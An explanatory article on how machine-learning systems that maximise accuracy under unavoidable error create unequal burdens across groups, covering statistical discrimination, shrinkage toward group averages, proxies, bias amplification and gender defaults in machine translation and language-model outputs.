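# Bias from maximising accuracy when a machine-learning system cannot be right every time

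## Prediction when some errors cannot be avoided

Machine learning makes computer programs by fitting them to past examples instead of having a programmer write the rules. Banks use such programs to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to estimate whether a patient is ill, and employers to sort job applications. In most of these uses, nobody can know the right answer when the decision is made, so the program will get some people wrong however well it is built. Its makers usually try to get as few people wrong as possible, which can produce results that many people call unfair. The remaining mistakes may affect one race, sex, age group or class more than another, and the program may raise its average accuracy by using patterns that people think no employer or bank should use.

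### From past cases to a decision

An employer may receive more job applications than anyone has time to read, but have records of past applicants. Each record contains features, which are the facts available when the decision was due, such as qualifications, years of experience and a test result. It also contains a label, which is the outcome the employer wants to predict and could only learn later, such as whether managers rated the person a good performer. A learning procedure searches for a formula that predicts the labels from the features with as little error as possible across the old records. The employer then applies the formula to new applicants, who have features but no label yet.

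For each new applicant, the formula usually gives a score, most often the estimated probability that the label is positive. The formula can be simple. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, built a credit score from only total assets, total debt and monthly income.

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a cutoff above which an applicant gets the interview or the loan. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes the best possible score and cutoff. Let X be the features and Y the label, with Y = 1 for a positive outcome. The ideal score for a person with features x is the true share of positive outcomes among everyone with those features, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). Accepting everyone whose r(x) is above 1/2 and rejecting everyone else gives the fewest errors that any rule can achieve. This cutoff is best only if wrongly accepting someone is exactly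 as bad as wrongly rejecting someone. Otherwise the cutoff moves, but *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that the best decision rule is still a fixed cutoff on the score where no fairness condition applies.

Nobody has the ideal score in practice, because working it out would take unlimited past cases. It is useful as a benchmark, since engineering cannot remove mistakes that the ideal rule would also make.

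### Errors that the best rule would still make

Suppose ten job applicants look identical in the data, with the same degree, experience and test result. Seven of them would succeed in the job and three would not. A fixed rule that uses only this data gives all ten the same answer, so it is right about seven if it accepts them and three if it rejects them. An employer could instead accept seven by lottery, which matches the true proportion, but that gets only 5.8 of the ten right on average. So no rule using only this data can be right about more than seven on average, and the remaining three mistakes are irreducible error.

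*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) defines the Bayes error as the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given task. It can be calculated by grouping people whose data are identical, taking the smaller of the share who would succeed and the share who would fail in each group, and averaging over the whole population. If half of all applicants belong to groups where 70% would succeed and the other half to groups where 90% would, the Bayes error is the average of 30% and 10%, or 20%.

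Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate this floor from the rest of a system's error. Measuring error by its square, as is usual for numerical outcomes, they write:

expected squared error = variation among people who look identical + squared gap between the system's estimate and their true average

A better algorithm or more past cases can reduce the second term, called learning error. The first term changes only when somebody changes the task, for example by recording another feature or choosing a different outcome to predict.

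Lundberg and colleagues draw their evidence from the Fragile Families Challenge, in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict the school grades of American 15-year-olds from 12,942 survey answers collected between birth and age nine. The best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Lundberg's team then interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse than that entry predicted.

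Some forecasts were wrong because the survey had missed relevant information. A girl identified as Lola had a neighbour who got her ready for school each morning and grandparents who gave her an address in a better school district, but the survey recorded neither. Her grade average was 3.75 out of 4, against a forecast of 3.04. In other cases the survey asked the right question but measured the answer too crudely. When asked how close she was to her mother, Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest of four options, so she looked the same in the data as children with far milder troubles at home. Her forecast was 2.71 and her average was 1.25. Other relevant events had not yet happened when the data were collected. Charles, who attended an online school, spent the one term that counted working from the basement, where he played video games.

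These explanations were made after the fact, and many children with a basement get good grades. The score of 0.19 also reflects both kinds of error, because the researchers had training data on only 2,121 children. The interviewers did find that the surprises had many small, personal causes, and they found no short list of extra survey questions that would have fixed the forecasts.

Chance also makes some errors unavoidable. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. To estimate how much chance alone limits such predictions, the researchers also simulated a population in which only age, partnership, the wish for children and biological chance determined births. A model given everyone's age, partnership status and wish for children identified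 between 83% and 99% of the people who went on to have a child, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception.

The last source of unavoidable error is the label itself. Two managers can watch the same employee and disagree about whether the work was good. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits such disagreement into two parts: people hold different views about the right label, and they express their own views inconsistently. Either way, a system that predicts the label cannot match everybody. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses such disagreement to estimate an error floor for GoEmotions, a collection of texts tagged by people with 28 emotion labels. The estimated floor is 0.3% for "grief" and 21.8% for "neutral", a label that is both common and ambiguous. The floor for a label like "good performer"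 is surely closer to the one for "neutral".

The word "irreducible" can mislead because, as Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, it describes error only relative to the information in hand. Better measurement may later remove an error that looks permanent today, and nobody can tell how much of the remainder is pure chance. They are right about the science, but an employer has to decide with the information available at the time, so the narrower sense is the relevant one for that decision. Stronger AI may not solve the problem either. In the Dutch contest, one team fine-tuned a large language model and another used a transformer, the type of network behind such models, trained on records of people's lives. Neither did better than an older method based on decision trees, and the tree-based model gained little from more data once it had about 100,000 training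 cases. The five best models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

### Counting the errors

An error rate alone does not show who the errors affected. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 are suitable, meaning they would do it well. A screening system shortlists 22 people, of whom 14 are suitable and 8 are not.

| | Shortlisted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 14 | 6 | 20 |
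| Unsuitable | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of the group with a positive label, is 20%. Accuracy is the share of all cases the system gets right. It correctly shortlists 14 suitable people and rejects 72 unsuitable people, so its accuracy is 86%. The true positive rate is the share of suitable people who are shortlisted, 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people who are shortlisted, 8 out of 80, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of shortlisted people who are suitable, 14 out of 22, or 64%.

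The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the same 14 people in the numerator. A suitable applicant cares about the true positive rate, 70%, which is their chance of getting through. The employer, who pays for the interviews, may care more about the positive predictive value, 64%.

A system can have high accuracy and still be almost useless. Rejecting all 100 applicants would be 80% accurate, only six points below the system in the table, but would shut out every suitable person. The problem gets worse as positive cases get rarer, and Ushio and colleagues point out that always predicting the majority outcome can bring the error rate close to zero. As an alternative, they discuss the balanced error rate, which averages the share of positive cases missed and the share of negative cases wrongly accepted. This rate is 20% for the system in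 the table and 50% for rejecting everyone.

Real results can look much like the invented ones. In the part of the Dutch contest that used government registers covering the whole population, 15% of people had a child. Sivak and colleagues report that the best model found 64% of these people and wrongly picked 9% of everyone else, and that 55% of the people it picked had a child. Those figures imply an accuracy of about 87%, compared with 85% for a forecast that nobody would have a child.

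The totals can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose the 20 suitable applicants were ten men and ten women, and the 14 of them who were shortlisted were nine men and five women. Every figure above would stay the same, but a suitable man would have had a 90% chance of being shortlisted, compared with 50% for a suitable woman.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Many people would call that last result biased, but they might mean quite different things. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the figures they cite. That departs from the makeup of the population, but no statistic can settle whether it also departs from a moral standard.

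In statistics, bias is systematic error in an estimate. A score that overstates everyone's chance of success by five percentage points is biased in this sense, even if it treats all groups alike. Engineers sometimes accept a little bias because a slightly biased estimate can vary less from sample to sample when data is scarce.

Bias can also mean prejudice in the training data. If managers have marked women down for years, a system that learns to predict their ratings will mark women down too. Criminal records raise the same problem, because they reflect whom the police chose to stop as well as who broke the law. Some researchers have treated this as almost the only kind of bias. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) recounts a 2020 dispute over a tool that sharpened a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that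 such systems are biased when their data is biased, and that the same tool trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African.

The third meaning, and the one discussed here, is the unequal burden that prediction itself creates, which can arise even when the data is clean. Stinson's example is the grading of British school-leavers in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled their final exams and officials used a formula to adjust the grades that teachers had given. The formula used every school's full record of past results, and it tied pupils so closely to their school's record that nobody could get the top grade at a school where nobody had got it before. Pupils at private schools tended to gain and pupils at state schools in poor areas tended to lose. Past results arguably already reflect unequal schooling, so the data was clean only in the sense of being complete. Still, recording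 the same results more carefully would not have helped a brilliant pupil at a weak school.

Reich's credit score is a purer case because its label, whether people had paid their rent, mortgage and utility bills, leaves little room for prejudice. The score did not use education, yet at every cutoff, people who had paid were less likely to be approved if they had no more than a high-school education. Reich attributes the gap to uncertainty, because incomplete information about individuals pulls their scores towards the average of people like them. This is close to what economists call statistical discrimination.

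A lender could try to close such a gap by gathering better information about the people the score serves badly, as Reich recommends. This would reduce the errors but not eliminate them, and somebody would still have to choose the cutoff. That leaves open the questions of who bears the remaining errors and who decides.

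## How uncertain estimates drift towards group averages

Suppose an applicant scores 80 on a job test, and people in her group have an average ability of 60 on the same scale. Her true ability is probably below 80. Test scores depend partly on luck, because people guess, sleep badly or happen to get familiar questions. More people in her group have a true ability of 70 than of 90, so someone who scores 80 is more likely to have an ability of 70 and have been lucky than to have an ability of 90 and have been unlucky. The estimate with the smallest average error therefore lies between 60 and 80.

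If ability and luck both follow bell curves, the best estimate is:

estimate = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

The weight γ (gamma) is the share of the variance in test scores that comes from real differences in ability. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if ability and luck both have a standard deviation of 10 points, γ is 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5, and the applicant's estimate is 70. The estimate is closer to the group average when the test gives weaker evidence about the individual. On a better test, where luck has a standard deviation of only 5, γ is 0.8 and the estimate is 76. On a worse test, where luck has a standard deviation of 20, γ is 0.2 and the estimate is 64.

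A machine-learning system that minimises its average squared error on past cases will produce much the same estimates as this formula without being programmed to use it, because the people who scored 80 in those cases went on to perform at about 70 on average. This becomes a problem when groups have different averages. An applicant from a group that averages 50 could give the same answers and score the same 80, but get an estimate of 65 instead of 70.

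### Statistical discrimination in economics

Economists worked this out in the early 1970s while trying to explain how human employers behave. The older theory was that employers discriminated out of prejudice, preferring not to work with certain people. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report from the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), calls this taste-based discrimination. In statistical discrimination, an employer without that preference uses group membership to fill in for missing information about the individual.

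Edmund Phelps set out the idea in a three-page article in 1972, *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes two ways his model produces unequal treatment. If a test is equally informative for everyone but one group has lower average skill, employers offer members of that group lower wages than other people with the same score. If the averages are equal but the test is noisier for one group, employers offer that group's high scorers less, and its low scorers more, than people with the same scores in the other group, because they estimate the noisier group's skills as closer to the average.

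Phelps took the differences between groups as given. Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971), a working paper published in a book in 1973, showed how employers' expectations could create them. In the model, as Fang and Moro describe it, two groups start identical and each worker decides whether to pay for training. Employers can see a worker's race for free but must pay to find out whether the worker is skilled.

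Employers' low expectations of a group can come true. Suppose a skilled worker is worth 100 to an employer, and checking whether an applicant is skilled costs 20. If employers expect 80% of a group to be skilled, they spend 25 on checks per skilled worker found, and competition between employers pushes the wage to 75. If they expect only 40%, they spend 50 and the wage is 50. Members of the second group then have less reason to pay for training, so fewer do. Records from this labour market would contain a real difference in skill, and a system trained on them would reproduce it accurately.

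Noise alone can have a similar effect. Fang and Moro describe a 1983 model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which workers choose an amount of training proportional to γ. A group whose test has a γ of 0.4 would train half as much as a group with 0.8, even if both started with the same talent.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, disputed what Phelps had shown. They defined economic discrimination as unequal pay for equal productivity, and found none in his model, because each group's average pay still matched its average productivity. But they also asked what estimate a worker of a given true ability could expect:

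expected estimate given true ability = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × true ability

With γ at 0.5, people whose true ability is 80 get an average estimate of 70 if their group averages 60, and 65 if it averages 50. If employers set pay by these estimates, each group's average pay matches its average ability, but equally able people from different groups are paid differently on average. Aigner and Cain called this inequality "profoundly disturbing", though they expected it to shrink as employers learned more about their workers.

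They also doubted that statistical theories explain most discrimination in pay. Where groups have equal average ability, a noisier test lowers a group's average pay only if employers dislike risk. The gaps they had in mind, perhaps 10 to 30% between black and white workers with the same schooling, seemed too large for dislike of risk to explain. Big firms can spread the risk over many hires, employers who mind risk least would bid up the wages of the underpaid group, and a large gap would give somebody a reason to sell a better test. These are fair objections to a theory of wages, but they seem weaker against a hiring cutoff, since a rejected applicant has no wage for a rival to bid up.

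### Noisier information and high cutoffs

Aigner and Cain considered cutoffs using a deliberately extreme case. Black and white applicants have the same range of ability, but the test is perfect for white applicants and worthless for black ones. The employer wants only people of above-average ability. Half of the white applicants qualify. Every black applicant gets an estimate equal to the average, so the employer hires none of them, despite having no prejudice and making the best possible use of the test.

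Competition for scarce jobs makes this worse. Fang and Moro describe a 1996 model by Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch in which members of one group can give employers more evidence about themselves. Employers' estimates for that group are more spread out, so more of the highest estimates belong to its members. As the number of applicants per job rises, the chance that members of this group take every job approaches 100%.

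Adjusting scores for noise can change which group passes more often. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) compares raw scores with scores pulled towards the average. Suppose two groups both average 60 in ability, with a standard deviation of 10, and the cutoff is 65. The noise in test scores has a standard deviation of 10 in one group and 20 in the other. On raw scores, about 36% of the first group and 41% of the noisier group pass, because noise lifts more of the noisier group above the cutoff. The adjustment reduces the error in the estimates, but it changes the pass rates to about 24% and 13%, turning the noisier group's small advantage into a large disadvantage.

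Lending gives some reason to expect unequal noise in practice. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that past discrimination can leave some applicants with patchier credit histories, which make predictions about them less certain. It adds that some of the uncertainty a lender measures may come from a badly fitted model, which could be fixed.

### A system that never sees the group

Reich shows why hiding workers' race or sex from an employer may change nothing, although it is the natural remedy in Aigner and Cain's model, where the employer looks at this information. The older model treats a test score as ability plus luck. Reich instead treats ability as a score plus whatever the score misses.

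A lender wants to know each applicant's ability to repay, A. The lender sees financial data but not group membership, and works out the best possible score S from that data. Everything the data leave out is an error ε (epsilon):

A = S + ε

Since S is the best estimate, ε averages zero at every score. Reich also assumes that the financial data account for the whole difference in average ability between the groups. Two applicants with the same score then have the same expected ability whichever group they come from, so the lender would gain nothing by learning the group.

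The lender starts from a score and asks about ability. An able applicant faces the opposite question, which is what score to expect given that ability. For bell curves, the standard formula for predicting one quantity from another gives:

expected score given true ability a = μ + [cov(S, A) / var(A)] × (a − μ)

Here μ is the group average, var is variance, and cov is covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. Because ε is unrelated to S, the covariance of S and A is just the variance of S. The fraction in brackets therefore becomes:

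γ = var(S) / (var(S) + var(ε))

This is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. Putting γ in place of the fraction and rearranging gives:

expected score given true ability a = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × a

The formula is the same as Aigner and Cain's, but this lender does not know which group an applicant belongs to. The group average still affects scores through the permitted features. If a group has lower average ability to repay and its incomes and savings reflect that, its members will tend to have lower scores. An unusually reliable member of that group is more likely to be reliable for reasons missing from the file, such as careful budgeting or relatives who would help in a bad month, and the lender's score does not take those into account.

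Reich illustrates the model with two groups whose average abilities are 0 and −1. The score and the error both have a variance of 1, so γ is 0.5. A strict lender accepts only scores above 1. If one person from each group has a true ability of 1, their expected scores are 0.5 and 0 respectively, and actual scores vary around these with a standard deviation of about 0.71. If better data raised γ to 0.9 while the total variation in ability stayed the same, the expected scores would be 0.9 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.42.

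| Two people of true ability 1 | Group average 0 | Group average −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chance of acceptance, γ = 0.5 | 24% | 8% |
| Expected score, γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of acceptance, γ = 0.9 | 41% | 32% |

The first applicant is three times as likely to get the loan as an equally able applicant from the other group. Better information helps both applicants and narrows the gap, but their expected scores differ by (1 − γ) times the difference in group averages, so the scores become equal only when prediction is perfect (γ = 1).

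The size of the effect also depends on the cutoff. Reich counts anyone with an ability above 0 as creditworthy. With γ at 0.5, a lender using the strict cutoff of 1 accepts about 29% of creditworthy people in the higher-average group and 9% in the lower one. With a lenient cutoff of −1, the lender accepts about 97% and 88%. Drift does not explain all of these gaps, because creditworthy people in the lower group tend to be only just creditworthy. Even a lender who could see ability perfectly would accept about 48% of creditworthy people in the higher group and 33% in the lower one at a cutoff of 1. *Decision System Engineering* similarly notes that the average quality of the people a system accepts can differ by group with no bias at all. The clearest evidence of drift is therefore a comparison between two equally able people from different groups.

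Reich also proves a result that does not assume bell curves. Suppose two groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect. The group with the lower base rate can match the other's true positive rate only if it makes up a larger share of the people accepted than of the people who would repay, or if decisions about its members are more reliable than decisions about the other group. If neither holds, its creditworthy members are less likely to get a loan than the other group's.

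Reich tested this on real people with the three-feature credit score. A logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, used people's answers to the US Census Bureau's Survey of Income and Program Participation to predict whether they would report paying their bills two years later. About 55% of the sample had studied beyond high school, and 93% of them had paid, compared with 89% of the rest. Less-educated people had a lower true positive rate and, at every cutoff, a lower false positive rate. So even among people who would not pay, those with more education had a better chance of approval.

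A difference of four percentage points in the base rate was enough to produce this pattern. The survey records only whether people paid, so it cannot be used to compare people of equal underlying ability, as the model can. It does show that removing group membership from the data did not prevent the pattern. Reich argues that removing data can even widen the gap, because it lowers γ.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies the theory of statistical discrimination to COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It argues that such a system can burden one group more than another even when its training data accurately represent the population.

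Evidence from actual hiring is more encouraging about better information. Autor and Scarborough studied a retail firm whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a job test over a year. Minority applicants did worse on the test, but the researchers found no measurable change in minority hiring. Median tenure rose by more than 10%, and productivity gains were as large among minority workers as among others. Their most plausible explanation is that both methods were unbiased, so the test made screening more precise without giving managers new negative information about minority applicants. The study covers one firm and compares the test with managers' judgement, so it doesn't show whether equally able applicants had equal chances under either method.

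### Hiding the group and showing it

Reich's assumption that the permitted features account for the whole difference between groups will often fail. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2020) examine a system that receives only a noisy measure of each person's true qualities, as an exam is a noisy measure of what a student knows. They make the other conditions as favourable as they can by giving the system unlimited data and correct labels, and by assuming that the same qualities lead to the same outcomes in both groups and that everyone's features contain the same amount of noise. Even under these conditions, the system's errors differ between the groups.

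Suppose two groups of equal size take the job test. Their average abilities are 60 and 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. Luck also affects everyone's scores, with a standard deviation of 10. If the system has no information about group membership, it pulls everyone's estimate towards the overall average of 55. Equally able people then get the same estimate on average, whichever group they belong to. But the average estimate is 2.2 points too low for the higher group and 2.2 points too high for the lower group, so the system understates the difference between the groups by 4.4 points.

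If the system does know the group, it pulls each person towards their own group's average. The average estimate for each group is now exactly right, but two equally able people from different groups get estimates that differ by 5 points. More noise makes both problems worse:

| Standard deviation of luck | Group hidden: gap between the groups' average errors | Group shown: gap between equally able people |
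|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 7.6 points | 8.0 points |

Each gap equals the difference between the group averages multiplied by the share of test-score variation that comes from noise. The columns differ slightly because a system without access to group membership treats the difference between groups as part of the variation in ability. More training data would not help, because Khani and Liang already assume an unlimited amount. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) finds that, with limited data, the same mistake in a shared model can also harm one group more than another if their features are distributed differently.

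Hiding group membership changes the estimates here. Members of the lower-average group gain on average, because the system can no longer use their group to lower their estimates. In Reich's model, hiding group membership changes nothing, because the financial data already contain everything it would have added. Whether doing so helps a disadvantaged group therefore depends on how much of that information the remaining features contain.

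Giving a system people's group membership has another drawback if society changes. Khani and Liang show that if the two groups become equal in average ability, the gap between their errors disappears at once for a system without that information. When a system has it, its predictions still reflect the old difference until new records dilute the old ones. After nine new batches of data, each as large as the original, about a tenth of the gap remains.

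Khani and Liang also added equal amounts of noise to three real datasets and, in separate experiments, deleted features one by one. They ran each experiment 100 times, with and without the column recording group membership. The datasets covered crime rates in 1,994 American communities, divided by race; the final grades of 649 secondary school students, divided by sex; and the final grades of 20,798 law students, divided once by race and once by sex.

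When the system could not see group membership, noise made it overestimate one group and underestimate the other in every case except law students divided by sex. That exception arose because male and female law students had almost identical average grades. Where the averages differed, a system that could see group membership gave it more weight as the noise increased, as the theory predicts.

The size of the errors followed a slightly different pattern. When a system is not given group membership, its estimates fit the larger group better. Among law students, 86% of whom were white, the added noise raised the squared error more for the minority. Including each student's race in the data removed that increase. None of these datasets meets the theory's ideal conditions, since the original features were already imperfect and the true relationships are not linear. The pattern largely held anyway,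 which is a reason to take the theory seriously even when those conditions are not met.

### Why deleting the group column is not enough

A proxy is a feature that carries information about group membership without naming the group. Khani and Liang give the example of university admissions, where an applicant's school or letter of recommendation may reveal their group. A system with many features can combine several weak proxies into a strong one. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), a paper on predicting credit defaults, cites 2022 research in which flexible mortgage models reconstructed applicants' race and sex from other variables.

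A system that isn't given people's group can therefore end up anywhere between the two columns of the table above. If the proxies predict group almost perfectly, equally able people from different groups will still get different estimates. If the proxies predict it very poorly, those people will get similar estimates, but the group averages will be wrong.

An employer or lender could also try to delete the proxies, but many of them are evidence about the job or the loan too. Income is some evidence of a borrower's group and stronger evidence of whether the borrower can repay. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when base rates differ, removing all the group information also removes all the predictive value.

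Suppose 30% of one group and 50% of the other would succeed in a job. An engineer transforms the features so that they have the same distribution in both groups among all applicants, among those who would succeed, and among those who would fail. Call the distribution among people who would succeed f₁ and the distribution among people who would fail f₀. Among all applicants, the features are then distributed as 0.3f₁ + 0.7f₀ in one group and 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₀ in the other. These can be equal only if f₁ and f₀ are the same, in which case the features cannot help predict who would succeed.

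The theorem rules out only complete removal of group information. An engineer can remove some of it and keep some of the predictive value, but somebody then has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

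## What happens when a system always gives the likeliest answer

A system may give an answer a score of only 70%, but it must still choose one translation, photo label or hiring decision. Suppose 70% of the people in an occupation are men, and a system must state each worker's sex with no other information. If it always answers "man", it is right 70% of the time, but its output includes no women. Answering "man" for a random 70% of workers and "woman" for the rest would give the correct proportions but reduce its accuracy to 58%.

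No mixture of answers beats always saying "man". If the system answers "man" with probability q, then:

expected accuracy = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Accuracy keeps rising as the system gives the majority answer more often, so training for accuracy alone turns a 70% majority in the data into a 100% majority in the output. Even a tiny majority has this effect. If 51% of the workers are men, always answering "man" is right 51% of the time, while answering in proportion is right 50.02% of the time. Always answering "man" therefore improves accuracy by less than one percentage point and leaves nearly half the workforce out of the output.

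### Bias amplification

Researchers speak of bias amplification when a system's answers are more lopsided than the data it learned from. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated how much of it the most accurate possible rule produces when the system has some evidence about each case. In their model the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for the two classes, and the task gets easier as the averages of the two curves move apart. For an occupation that is 70% male, their formula gives these results:

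| Distance between the averages, in standard deviations | Share of workers the best rule labels "man" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no evidence) | 100% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 70% |
| 1 | 83% | 75% |
| 2 | 73% | 86% |
| 3 | 71% | 94% |

The exaggeration shrinks as the evidence improves. Leino's team proves that, until it disappears, any attempt to remove it from the most accurate rule lowers accuracy. They found that the exaggeration also shrank with better evidence in real data. In a dataset on drug use, where the evidence was weak, a simple classifier predicted the more common class for 90% of cases, although its true share was 78%. In a dataset on breast cancer, where the evidence was strong, the excess was only two percentage points.

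Some bias amplification does not improve accuracy. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, gives weak clues too much weight when training data is scarce. If most of the weak clues point towards one class, the system predicts that class too often, even when both classes are equally common. Leino and colleagues removed such clues from a network that labelled photographs of celebrities as attractive or not, which eliminated 95% of its bias without making it less accurate.

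*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known measurements, which are for systems that label what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. The main collection had about 60,000 images of 212 activities. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the system's labels for cooking. For serving, the share of men fell from 40% to 12%. Across all the activities, the share of the majority sex grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and in a second collection, labelled with 66 kinds of object, it grew by 3.6 points. Fewer than half of the activities became more lopsided, but in those that were already at least 70% one sex, the majority's share grew by an average of 7.2 points.

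Zhao's team then adjusted the labels for the whole batch of test images, aiming to bring each activity's sex ratio within five points of the ratio in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects. Accuracy on activities fell only from 24.14% to 24.01%, partly because the correction changes the labels the system was least sure of, and replacing an answer that is 51% likely to be right with one that is 49% likely loses very little accuracy.

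In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) criticised Zhao's measure for mixing different kinds of amplification and ignoring how common each group is. A system might guess that a person is a woman because the person is cooking, or guess that a person is cooking because she is a woman. Their replacement measures these two directions separately.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used the new measure to find out when amplification happens. They divided collections of small images into two classes and inverted some of the images, controlling how often inversion occurred in each class. Inversion stood in for a social group. When inversion and class were unrelated, the networks amplified nothing. When they were partly related, the networks usually exaggerated the link, most of all early in training, because inversion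 is easier to detect than the object in the image. Hall's team then trained networks to detect inversion instead, with the object as the "group". Early in training, these networks weakened the link.

Amplification in these experiments therefore occurred mainly where the group was easier to recognise than what the network had to predict. Job applications may well be similar, since a name or a graduation date reveals sex or age more readily than anything on the page reveals future performance. But Hall's experiments used only artificial groups and image labels, so this comparison is a guess. The most accurate training setting in those experiments was also not the one with the least amplification.

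An accurate rule can create a disparity that was not in the data. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two women and two men, where one woman and one man had the good outcome. The only feature is a performance measure, which is high for the successful woman and low for the other three people. Predicting success from this measure is correct for three of the four people, but it predicts success for one of the two women and neither of the men.

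### Missing positive outcomes

When the positive outcome is rare, a system that always gives the likeliest answer predicts too few positives. *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2023) discusses a standard dataset of American adults in which 30% of the men and 12% of the women had high incomes. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted high incomes for 25% of the men and 9% of the women. It therefore predicted 17% too few high incomes for men and 25% too few for women, who were the minority in the data.

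O'Neill and Costello offer two explanations. One is that a system judges a new person by similar people in its data, and a minority has fewer of them. If K out of N similar people had a high income, and every underlying rate was equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate for the next person is (K + 1)/(N + 2). The estimate is 94% for a man if all 16 similar men had a high income, but 83% for a woman if all 4 similar women did. The other is the 50% cutoff. When few people in a group have high incomes, few of its members belong to a subgroup where more than half do.

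The cutoff seems to explain more than small samples do. Estimates of 94% and 83% are far above the 50% cutoff, so the adjustment for small samples would not change either prediction. O'Neill and Costello also tested a decision tree on more than 70 subsets of the income data and of the COMPAS data on reoffending. A measure that combined base rates with small samples had a correlation of 0.56 with the under-prediction in the income data and 0.85 in the COMPAS data. Base rates alone had correlations of 0.50 and 0.86, so including small samples added little. The researchers conclude that small samples were not a major cause in the COMPAS data.

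### Translation and invented people

Translation often forces a system to choose a gender. Basque has no grammatical gender, but Spanish and French usually need a masculine or feminine word for a person's job. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, by having them translate 1,827 Basque sentences that mention occupations without revealing anyone's sex. All 15 favoured masculine forms. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, but the masculine form for that job appeared more than 20 times as often as the employment figures would predict. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine.

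The most likely word in a system's training text can differ from the most likely fact about a worker. Spanish and French writers use masculine forms for people in general, so those forms are common even for jobs mostly done by women. GPT-5 followed the employment figures most closely, with a correlation of 0.49 in Spanish, compared with 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) found that Google Translate's translations from Hungarian into English matched people's perceptions of jobs better than the actual statistics.

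A strong default can also override information in the text. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, tested English sentences translated into Italian. When the English used "they", the language model Llama 2 used masculine forms 85% of the time, and a version trained to follow translation instructions did so 75% of the time. When the English pronoun was "she", Llama 2 got the gender right in only 23% of cases, against 52% for the instruction-trained version. However, the instruction-trained version was less accurate for "he", at 73% against 81%.

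In a later paper, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), the same team experimented on attention heads, the components of such models that carry information between words. They switched off a few heads that respond strongly to feminine cues. Feminine translations got much worse, while masculine ones hardly changed. This fits the idea that the models default to masculine forms and need explicit evidence to use feminine ones.

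Language models asked to invent workers in one occupation usually give almost all of them the same gender. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models for more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations. They made each request separately, so a model could not balance one profile against another. In the typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium had the same gender. The most common gender accounted for 99% of profiles from GPT-4 and 89% from Gemini 2.5.

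The single answer sometimes went against the stereotype. In 16% of the combinations of model and occupation, the model's majority gender was the opposite of the real one, usually because the model made a male-dominated job mostly female. Women are 23% of American chefs but made up between 59% and 100% of the chefs the models invented. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in reality. Van der Linden's team suspects that the companies' efforts to reduce bias over-corrected. Those efforts seem to have changed which answer some models give without making the answers more varied.

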